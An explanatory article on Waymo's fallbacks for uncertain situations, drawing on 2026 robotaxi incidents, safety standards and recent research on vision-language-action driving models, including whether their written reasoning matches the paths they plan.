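A driverless car that finds no acceptable path can slow down, stop or ask a person for advice. The company that runs it can also keep it away from places and conditions where it is likely to have difficulty. Waymo uses all these fallbacks, and each depends on assumptions that can be wrong.

| Fallback | What triggers it | What it presupposes |
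|---|---|---|
| Slowing or stopping | The car detects a hazard or its own doubt | The car notices in time, and going slower or standing still is safer there |
| A narrower operational design domain | The company learns of a hazard from a forecast, a map or an earlier incident | Someone can tie the hazard to a place, a time or the weather |
| Remote assistance | The car sends a question | The car notices its doubt, and a person answers correctly and in time |

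### Slowing down for a flood

Slowing down makes a collision less severe and gives the car more time to identify what is ahead. A car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 40 metres to stop from 40 mph, but only 10 metres from 20 mph. If the car can't yet classify a shape ahead as a bag or a rock, it can slow down, get closer and still stop if the shape is a rock.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo said in its recall report to NHTSA that the car detected water it might not be able to get through and continued at reduced speed. The water was impassable. Four days later, Waymo decided to recall 3,791 vehicles (recall 26E026) because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

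The car had detected the hazard, which is the step that uncertainty estimates and detectors of unfamiliar inputs are meant to help with, but it responded poorly. Slowing suits hazards that become clearer up close or do less harm at low speed. Deep water doesn't reliably do either, because the surface can hide the depth however close the car gets, and a car can float or stall even at walking pace.

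A rough calculation shows that even slight doubt can justify stopping. Suppose that a detour adds five minutes and that driving into impassable water is as bad as ten hours of delay. The car should turn back whenever the chance that the water is impassable exceeds 5/600, or about 0.8%. Slowing down changes this threshold only if it makes the water less harmful.

A stopped car can be hit from behind or block the road. SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that a car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. At level 4, the level Waymo claims, the car has to reach that state without a person taking over.

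In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has spent four years pushing for a minimum requirement for what counts as a minimal risk condition. If a car keeps moving safely or reaches such a condition while it waits for advice, he considers level 4 the right label. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he thinks the label should arguably be level 3, which relies on a person who is ready to take over. His objection seems right, since stopping in the middle of a junction is hardly safe for everyone else, even if it may be easy for the software.

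### Keeping cars away from hazards

On the day of the flood, without waiting for new driving software, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Narrowing the operational design domain is attractive mainly because it is quick. The company can keep the car away from roads that may flood without having to teach it to judge the depth of water.

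However, someone has to predict which roads will flood. A storm forecast and a map of low-lying roads may work well for heavy rain, but not for a burst water main on a dry day. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. This suggests the April limits were too narrow. NHTSA also reminded Waymo in a letter that the company still had to describe a permanent remedy.

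Planned roadworks should be easier to avoid than floods, because the authorities know in advance which lanes they will close and when. Waymo has still had trouble avoiding them on freeways.

### Closed freeway lanes, from April to November 2026

Waymo's robotaxis began using freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones, one on the 11th and five on the 19th. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures.

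On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, bringing the total to 13 entries in just over five weeks. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. Elliot Slade, who rode through a construction zone with his fiancée that month, told CBS News that the car sped up despite warning signs, lights and police in the distance, and that he thought they were going to die. Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway.

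Waymo decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles (recall 26E035). In its report, Waymo told NHTSA that the problem had two causes. The cars had sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and had sometimes given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The remedy used all three fallbacks. A car would slow down if it detected that it might be in a construction zone, Waymo would do more to identify planned zones beforehand, and remote staff would have more ways to help a car that entered one. Waymo also updated the software that recognises and ranks these hazards. It began installing the update on 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June.

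Waymo cars started entering closed lanes again in the autumn. According to Rivers, Waymo's next recall filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass the police traffic break on Interstate 280 and briefly drove onto the shoulder before officers blocked it.

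California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, for both testing and passenger service. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones with construction workers and equipment. CBS News reports that, according to the DMV, the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over the incidents in May. Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets.

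On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles (26E086) over the closed lanes. As of 30 November, it had no remedy ready and its freeway service was still suspended.

Waymo says the circumstances behind the recall were unusual and the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries, according to The Straits Times. It also says it is working with the DMV to resume freeway driving, and that its surface-street service, which provides over half a million trips a week, continues to operate safely. The ban does not cover surface streets or freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel.

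No one was injured, but 11 entries are too few to show that such entries are safe. Even if each entry had an independent 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no collisions. Several cars entered the same zone, so these entries provide less evidence than 11 independent ones would.

The DMV was concerned that cars kept driving into places where people work on foot, months after a fix meant to prevent this. It did not claim that anyone had been hurt. The continued incidents seem a reasonable ground for a ban, although they don't prove that the fix was useless. Cars may have entered closed lanes less often per freeway mile after June than before, but checking this requires the mileage as well as the number of incidents.

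The restrictions also had to grow as the hazards became harder to predict. Waymo can mark a planned closure on a map, but police can start a traffic break on any freeway without notice. To reliably keep its cars away from traffic breaks using a map, Waymo would have to exclude every freeway and lose all the ordinary freeway trips the cars could have handled.

### A question with the wrong answer

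A car can ask a person about a hazard that no map or forecast includes. Waymo's remote assistance agents can look at the scene and advise the car, but they do not drive it. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. A separate team in the United States can move a stopped vehicle after a crash or safety incident. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told Congress it had never used that ability on US roads, and that its cars can reject an agent's suggestion.

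Remote assistance works much better for a car stopped at an unusual junction than for a moving car with a child running in front of it, because the car has to wait for a person to answer.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin met a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. It was a clear day, and the bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The NTSB's preliminary account describes what happened next:

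1. The Waymo, which had no passengers, stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth vehicle passed the bus, this time on the Waymo's side of the road.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed.

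There was no crash. The car detected its uncertainty, stopped and sent the right question to an agent, so the fallback worked until the agent answered. The NTSB has not yet determined why the answer was wrong. Passing traffic may have made the bus look inactive, but poor video or a moment's inattention could equally be the cause.

KnowNo would also have acted on the wrong answer. A more cautious car could treat the answer as evidence. Suppose its software gives a 90% chance that the signals are active, and agents answer this kind of question correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the weights are 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 for active signals and 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098 for inactive ones. The chance that the signals are active is still about 16%, which is far too high to drive past children.

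If a second agent also said "No", the chance would fall to 0.4%, assuming the agents' mistakes were independent. They might not be, because both could be looking at the same unclear video. Asking twice also doubles the agents' workload, which matters when many cars need help at once.

### Hundreds of cars with the same question

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote assistance before going. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment. The checks had worked during smaller power cuts.

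Waymo (2026) gave its fullest account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some traffic lights failed as early as noon, and Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and answers took longer. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some of them at junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

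Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals over the day, but also made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they apparently needed outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Reports that over 1,500 cars stalled, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), seem to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars, which made about two stops each on average.

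The stopped cars also obstructed emergency crews. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to a fire and at the substation, where the first crew arrived at 2:20 pm, well before the surge in requests. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

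Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had to move one of its cars, while the city documented at least four. The city says its figures are probably too low because its staff were busy with the emergency. It also acknowledges that the harm done by the cars is hard to separate from the harm done by the power cut.

A company can staff remote assistance efficiently when its cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons. In a power cut, hundreds of cars need help at once for the same reason. The following illustrative calculation uses the reported figures of 70 agents and about 3,000 cars, and rounds the number of cars in the area without power to 800. The other numbers are invented.

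Suppose each request takes an agent two minutes, so 70 agents can answer 35 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every 200 minutes, and the fleet sends 15 requests a minute. That keeps about 30 agents busy, so a car almost never has to wait.

| | Normal day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a minute from the 800 cars | 4 | 40 |
| Requests a minute from the other 2,200 cars | 11 | 11 |
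| Total | 15 | 51 |
| Answers a minute | 15 | 35 |

In the power cut, each of the 800 cars sends a request once every 20 minutes, and the queue at first grows by 16 requests a minute. It eventually levels off because a car waiting for an answer doesn't send another request. If the agents first answer the 11 requests a minute from elsewhere, they can answer 24 a minute from the dark area. Requests from that area fall to 24 a minute when only 480 cars are still driving. The other 320 are standing still, each for an average of about 13 minutes.

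On these numbers, doubling the staff would prevent the queue. Giving the cars enough information about the power cut that each asked only once an hour would also prevent it, since total demand would then be about 24 requests a minute. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. A sudden rise in questions about dark signals also triggers an internal alert. Waymo told city supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but did not say how many people it had added.

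The illustration leaves out ways in which delays can cause more delays. Smith saw in images of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent may have to free a particular car before the one behind it can move. He suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow faster than a shortage of staff alone would. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said it had since created a kind of triage system. Smith also notes that if the power cut had taken down all wireless communication, the cars could not have received any advice.

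Marking a blackout on a map helps only with later blackouts. If an earthquake, a phone outage or a smoke cloud left the whole fleet uncertain in a way Waymo had not prepared for, the cars would again request human help and block the road while they waited, unless they could at least pull over.

### What the safety standards ask about unknown hazards

The standards ISO 21448 and UL 4600 both deal with dangers that nobody has listed. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing is broken but the sensors or software are not good enough for the situation. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer has to make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe, for example by improving the software or narrowing the operational design domain. The developer also has to search for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation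 and road tests, and to set and justify a target for the remaining risk.

The freeway incidents show how hard it is to apply this sorting. If driving past a ramp-closure sign was an unknown hazard before April 2026, it was a known one afterwards. The entries in October could mean that Waymo had not fixed that hazard, or that the cars had met a different one, such as an unusual layout of cones. The answer depends on how broadly the engineers define a scenario. The fix failed if the scenario is "any closed lane", but if every layout counts as a separate scenario, each new failure looks like a newly discovered hazard.

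UL 4600 requires a safety case, a written argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for every claim. It lists topics that the argument has to address and requires independent assessment. It also requires monitoring after release, which can be used to check the specific claims in the safety case. For example, a safety case might claim that cars enter closed freeway lanes less than once per million freeway miles. Every entry would count against that claim, even if nobody was hurt, so the company would have to act before the first injury. The argument covers people as well as software, so it should also include claims about how often remote agents are wrong and how long cars wait for them in a city-wide emergency.

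These standards can require a company to search for hazards, document the search and respond to what it finds, but they can't require it to find a particular hazard, because nobody can list in advance everything it should find. An assessor can criticise a weak search, such as one that never tested remote assistance with hundreds of simultaneous requests, but even a thorough search can miss a backwards-facing pickup truck. Both standards are voluntary unless a law, permit or contract makes them binding, and companies set many of the targets themselves.

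Regulators have stronger powers, but in these cases they used them after something had gone wrong. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the power cut shows the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance. San Francisco wants California to require emergency plans that scale with a company's fleet. Companies would have to consult local agencies about these plans and test the plans in joint exercises. They would also have to tell the city, on request, where their cars stop and for how long.

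Waymo told the commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that the current rulemaking needed to address. It argued that its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals and that it had already identified improvements. This is a fair defence of how the cars recognise a dark signal, but it does not address the city's point about preparing for larger fleets and larger emergencies.

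The city's proposal has the advantage that nobody has to predict the next rare event. A plan for clearing hundreds of stationary cars from the road would be useful whether the cause was a power cut, an earthquake or a software fault. A 2024 California law already set one requirement of this kind, giving robotaxi companies until 1 July 2026 to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

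## Driving models that reason about unfamiliar scenes

Waymo's cars send questions to remote agents because a person can often work out what a scene means without having seen one like it. Some researchers expect neural networks trained on huge amounts of text and images to do the same inside the car. Yu and colleagues give the example of a ball rolling into the street. A model that has learned from text that children chase balls can infer that a child may follow. It can then slow the car before a child appears, even if the driving recordings it was trained on include no such scene.

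A car needs the same kind of inference when an officer waves traffic through a red light. A detector of unfamiliar pixels would miss this event. The web contains many pictures of officers directing traffic and many pages explaining that their signals override the lights, so a model that can connect the two needs neither a rule for this event nor a recording of it.

### From camera images to a path

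A vision-language-action model usually starts as a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web. Developers then train it further on recordings of driving. In the car, it works roughly as follows:

1. The software cuts the camera images into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers that a language model can process alongside words.
2. The language model takes in these numbers, the car's recent movement and an instruction such as "turn right".
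3. It writes its reasoning a word or part of a word at a time, for example: "A tow truck is pulling a pickup that sticks out into my lane. I will slow down and stay behind it."
4. A decoder produces a path, typically a list of positions for the next few seconds.
5. Ordinary control software steers and brakes along that path.

The written reasoning does not always determine the path. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) describes how the link between reasoning and path differs between models. AutoVLA uses the same network to write its reasoning and then its actions. Alpamayo, a family of models from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has a separate decoder that can use both the text and stored information from the images. OneVL computes its path from internal numbers that exist before it writes any text, so the text cannot affect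 the path.

Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *SteerVLA*, link the two more closely by using two models. The first describes the other road users in the scene and writes a short instruction, such as to slow down and move slightly left. The second produces the path from the image and that instruction, without seeing the rest of the reasoning. To create training examples, the team had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite describe how the car moved in existing recordings.

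### A slow model beside a fast planner

Driving models take time to write out their reasoning. On one graphics processor, SteerVLA needs 2.51 seconds per decision, and a car at 45 mph travels 50 metres in that time. The delay does not affect its test results because the simulator waits for each answer. Gao and colleagues had not tried to make SteerVLA faster, but they expect standard techniques to help. Yu and colleagues consider the conflict between slow reasoning and the need to control a car within milliseconds to be unresolved.

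In 2023, Amine Elhafsi and colleagues proposed an approach that needs less computation. A fast conventional planner drives the car, and a language model serves only as a monitor. An object detector lists what the camera sees, and the language model checks whether anything on the list could mislead the car, such as a stop sign on the back of a truck. In 2024, Rohan Sinha and colleagues added a quick first check that compares a numerical summary of each scene with summaries of ordinary ones. The software runs the language model only if the scene looks unusual, and the planner keeps a safe fallback available until the model responds.

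This solves the problem of delay only if the quick check flags the scene early enough. Suppose the monitor takes 2.5 seconds and the fallback is to brake at 4 metres per second squared. At 45 mph, the car travels 50 metres during the wait and another 50 while braking, so the check has to flag the scene at least 100 metres away. If it doesn't flag the truck and its stop sign as unusual, the software never queries the language model.

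In *HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026), a large model in the cloud writes notes about hazards and how to respond to them, and a small planner uses those notes along with the camera images. The experiments used notes prepared in advance, so they can show whether good notes improve the planned path, but not whether the notes would arrive in time.

### The tests built on rare events

Waymo has published a collection of difficult scenes for testing models that turn camera images into paths. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a similar collection with written explanations, using recordings from the self-driving company Motional. Wagner and colleagues recorded theirs, KITScenes LongTail, in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. In two other tests, the model drove in a simulator. Gao and colleagues used Bench2Drive, a set of simulated routes.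 In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo in AlpaSim, which reconstructs real scenes.

| Test | Size | Choice of events | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's long-tail set | 22.3 hours, 12 US cities | Difficult scenes, such as roadworks and debris | Human ratings of paths, up to 10 |
| KITScenes LongTail | 1,000 scenes of 9 seconds | Closures, accidents, bad weather and whatever an older dataset rarely contains | Closeness to several reference paths, up to 10 |
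| nuReasoning | 20,000 clips of 20 seconds | A language model rated difficulty and people checked | Answers to questions, and planned paths |
| Bench2Drive, long-tail part | 11 of 220 simulated scenarios | Picked by the SteerVLA team | Driving score, up to 100 |
| AlpaSim | 53 simulated events | Types such as roadworks and uncommon vehicles | Driving score and collisions |

In Waymo's dataset, raters score a few possible paths for each scene, and a planner earns points when its path is close to a highly rated one. Good planners now score about 8 out of 10.

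For nuReasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the difficulty of each stretch of driving from 1 to 10, and people checked those rated 5 or higher, accepting 82% of them. To qualify, an event had to make the car brake, yield, change lanes or otherwise alter its behaviour, so an odd object alone was not enough. Huang and colleagues found that training on the written explanations improved planning even when the model wrote no text while driving. If this holds up, reasoning can be useful during training without slowing the model down on the road.

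SteerVLA scored 90.7 on all of Bench2Drive, compared with 85.9 for SimLingo, the best earlier model in the comparison. Its lead was 4.8 points overall and 8.0 on the 11 long-tail scenarios, which would fit with reasoning helping most in unusual events. But 2.9 of the 4.8 points came from splitting the work between two models while using SimLingo's original training labels. Written reasoning and more detailed instructions together added the remaining 1.9.

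Without further training, Alpamayo R1 collided in 59% of the long-tail events in AlpaSim and version 1.5 in 61%, although both write out their reasoning before they act.

### Reasoning that the car does not follow

KITScenes LongTail tests whether a model's planned path matches the actions it describes in text. For each scene, Wagner and colleagues compared the steering and acceleration in the text with those in the planned path, for the first three seconds and for the next two. Software matched the wording to standard actions, such as slowing down or steering left.

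They also scored the path itself. A path like the human expert's gets 10 points, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed gets 7, and a reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the instruction gets 4. Leaving the road gets 1 and a crash gets 0. The score falls as the path moves away from its closest reference path, so a path that is 75% similar to the wrong-speed reference gets 0.75 × 7, or 5.25. A jerky or winding path can also lose up to two points.

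The team used a simple model of how a car moves to convert the written actions into a second path, so they could test whether the text or the original path was better. The last column shows the share of disagreements in which the second path scored higher, excluding ties.

| Model | All four actions agree | Score of model's own path | Score of path from its text | Text wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
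| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 | 76% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 4.40 | 4.55 | 68% |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 4.05 | 4.10 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 4.18 | 4.31 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 3.57 | 3.89 | 85% |
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 | 86% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 | 46% |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 | 38% |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 2.15 | 3.49 | 80% |

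Even the most consistent model failed to carry out at least one of its written actions in half the scenes. The figures look somewhat worse than they are, because a scene counts as full agreement only if all four actions match. Alpamayo 2's text and path agreed on 56% of individual actions. If each action had an independent 56% chance of matching, all four would match only 10% of the time.

The software's misreadings probably explain little of the disagreement. In a separate check, it recognised 99% of reworded English actions, an error rate that would reduce perfect agreement on four actions to about 96%. A model's full reasoning may be harder to interpret than those short phrases, but hardly by enough to explain figures of 14% or 30%. The general-purpose models were also inconsistent about as often in Spanish and Chinese as in English.

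Eight of the ten models described better driving in their text than in the paths they produced. Wagner and colleagues conclude that these models reason adequately but are poor at turning words into paths. This is plausible for models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not built to output coordinates. But the team tuned the simple car model on 500 scenes from the same dataset and did not tune the ten models on it, so some of the text's advantage may come from that tuning.

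The exceptions are the two Alpamayo models, also the best planners, whose own paths scored higher than their written plans. The method may underrate the written plans, because a few standard actions cannot express a precise manoeuvre. Even the human expert's driving scored only 5.93 after the team reduced it to these actions.

Wagner and colleagues then removed the reasoning. Alpamayo 2's score rose from 5.06 to 5.10, Alpamayo 1.5's from 4.69 to 4.81 and AutoVLA's from 3.13 to 3.30, while OneVL's fell from 3.91 to 3.85. They also made the Alpamayo models write increasingly random text, until it was nonsense. Agreement between text and path dropped sharply, but the paths got only moderately worse, apparently because the decoder was relying mostly on the images.

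These results weaken another of the paper's findings, that reasoning models handle rare scenes better than other learned planners. Three planners that do not reason in words scored 2.74, 3.29 and 3.52. OneVL and both Alpamayo models beat all three, but AutoVLA did not. Alpamayo 2 scores just as well without its text, so its lead must come from something else. Training it to explain its driving may have taught it more, as the nuReasoning results suggest, or it may have had better data or a better design.

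### Why the scores are hard to trust

How closely a planned path matches a human driver's is a poor measure of safety. Suppose a human driver passes a cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare. One planner chooses a path a metre further from the cyclist and another chooses one a metre closer. Both have an error of one metre, but the second leaves a gap of only half a metre.

In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) present FluidTest, a method in which people see a planner's path and the human driver's path in the same scene and judge whether the planner adds a threat. They used it on 151 scenes from Waymo's dataset with three planners: Poutine, which is based on a vision-language model; RAP, which is not; and their own planner, VMA.

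| Planner | Average distance from human path | Paths that add any threat | Paths that add a collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

Poutine stayed closest to the human path but added the most threats. A high score in Waymo's human ratings did not rule out an added threat either, since 40% of the paths in the highest-rated group added one. One path rated a perfect 10 failed to yield to a cyclist, although the human driver had yielded.

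The 65% includes paths that did not come close to a crash, because FluidTest's 32 kinds of threat include poor lane choice and other low-quality driving, and people also mark possible future risks. The most consistent labels came from three of the project's own researchers, who agreed with each other 79% of the time. Sun and colleagues also left out scenes where the outcome was obviously unclear, and reasoning may matter most in those scenes.

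KITScenes LongTail reduces the problem by accepting several manoeuvres, but it still scores a path without letting the car drive it. Its scores had a correlation of 0.59 with driving scores from a simulator, so they accounted for about a third of the variation in those scores.

The choice of events also limits what these tests can show. Researchers usually collect rare events by naming some types and searching for examples, so their tests consist largely of those types. Doing well on roadworks and accidents doesn't show that a model can handle other kinds of event. A pickup being towed backwards may be included only if it happens to fit one of the named types.

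Some of the types are common on German roads but uncommon in nuScenes, an older dataset from Boston and Singapore. Wagner and colleagues counted night driving as long-tail partly because about 88% of nuScenes shows daytime, and they included overtaking at over 100 km/h because cars in nuScenes rarely exceed 60. In nuReasoning, people chose which clips to check based on Gemini's ratings, so a strange scene that Gemini rated as ordinary would have been left out. The collection is therefore least reliable for the scenes that a similar model is most likely to misjudge.

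Training on the web also makes it hard to know which scenes are unfamiliar to a model. A developer can search a company's driving recordings for backwards pickups, but cannot easily search all of a large language model's training data. That data may include photographs of such pickups or news reports about the Waymo crashes in Phoenix. A correct answer could therefore come from memory rather than reasoning, which would make it weaker evidence that the model can handle the next strange scene.

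### Adding generated views of rare events

If reasoning is not enough, developers can train the model on more rare events. Many are already on dashcam video, but a driving model needs views from several cameras and a dashcam usually provides only one. OpenLongTail generates the missing views:

1. It estimates from the video how the camera moved.
2. It uses that movement and estimated distances to work out which parts of the front view the other cameras would also have seen.
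3. A video-generating network fills in the rest, using the views it has already made so that neighbouring ones match.

The events are real, so only the missing camera views are synthetic. Liu and colleagues trained Alpamayo R1 further on different mixtures of data and tested it in AlpaSim.

| Further training | Driving score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 randomly chosen recordings | 0.716 | 11.1% |
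| The same, plus NVIDIA's rare events with real side views | 0.764 | 0% |
| The same, plus NVIDIA's rare events with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| The row above, plus Waymo's rare events with generated side views | 0.748 | 5.6% |

Generated views worked nearly as well as real ones, which is useful because dashcam video is plentiful. But most of the improvement came from the 10,000 random recordings. The test is also small. Liu and colleagues ran 53 events, but the collision rates after further training match counts out of 18 (11.1% is 2/18, for example). If those rates come from only 18 events, training on the rare scenes prevented two collisions, and having no collisions in 18 events is compatible with a true rate of up to 15%.

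Adding Waymo's events raised the scores for cyclists, roadworks and uncommon vehicles but lowered the score for complex junctions. Liu and colleagues explain that Waymo's set has too few junctions where people direct traffic or cones mark the way. More data therefore helps most when it resembles the events the car will meet, so developers have to predict those events. Generated views can also be misleading. If the driver in a dashcam video stayed in lane because a car was alongside, but the network generates an empty lane there, Alpamayo learns from a scene in which the driver's choice makes no sense.

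### Reasoning, more data, or neither

Gao and colleagues expect common sense from vision-language models to carry over to unfamiliar situations. SteerVLA's larger lead on long-tail scenarios supports this expectation, as do the eight models whose text described better driving than the paths they planned. However, the two best planners in KITScenes LongTail did slightly better without their text.

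Liu and colleagues emphasize data more. Their strongest evidence is that ordinary recordings cut collisions from 59% to 11% in a model that could already reason. In Canevaro and colleagues' tests, a planner that had practised in simulation also coped relatively well with new cities. But none of these results shows that a model can handle an event unlike anything in its training data.

The two approaches are compatible, since written reasoning can be used as training data. A more serious objection is that neither gives the car a way to detect its own mistakes. If a developer used disagreement between the written reasoning and the path as a warning, Alpamayo 2 would trigger it in 86% of the KITScenes LongTail scenes.

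Wagner and colleagues argue that a model's written reasoning is more trustworthy for checking the model than people commonly assume, because it often describes a better action than the one the model takes. Engineers may be able to use this reasoning after a failure to find out whether the model understood the scene. It is less useful to a passenger, because the car may not follow the sensible plan it has written.

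A model's text can match its path and still be false. For example, a model could report a nonexistent child behind a parked van, write that it will slow down, and then slow down. KITScenes LongTail would count this as full agreement, because it compares only the actions in the text with those in the path.

The human checks in nuReasoning give some idea of how often such text is wrong. Experts disagreed with about 15% of Gemini's explanations of what the car did, and with 24% of its judgements about what would have happened if the car had acted differently. These figures cover every kind of mistake, not only invented objects. When writing the explanations, Gemini also had the advantage of being given the path the car went on to take, which isn't available to a car on the road.

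Language models may also be weak monitors without special training. Sun and colleagues asked several of them which planned paths added a threat. Roughly half of the paths did. ChatGPT 5.4-Mini gave no false alarms but found only 8% of the threats. Qwen3.5 9B, an openly available model, found 46%, but a third of its alarms were false. A smaller Qwen model trained on people's answers found every threat in a small test, but a quarter of its alarms were false. This large improvement came from labelled examples rather than general knowledge. The share of false alarms would be far higher on ordinary roads, where threats are much rarer.

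A driving model's written reasoning does not come with a reliable measure of confidence. A sentence such as "the lane ahead is clear" reads the same whether the model is right or wrong. Developers can calibrate a probability for such a sentence, as KnowNo did for household tasks, but that probability is dependable only for scenes like those used to calibrate it.
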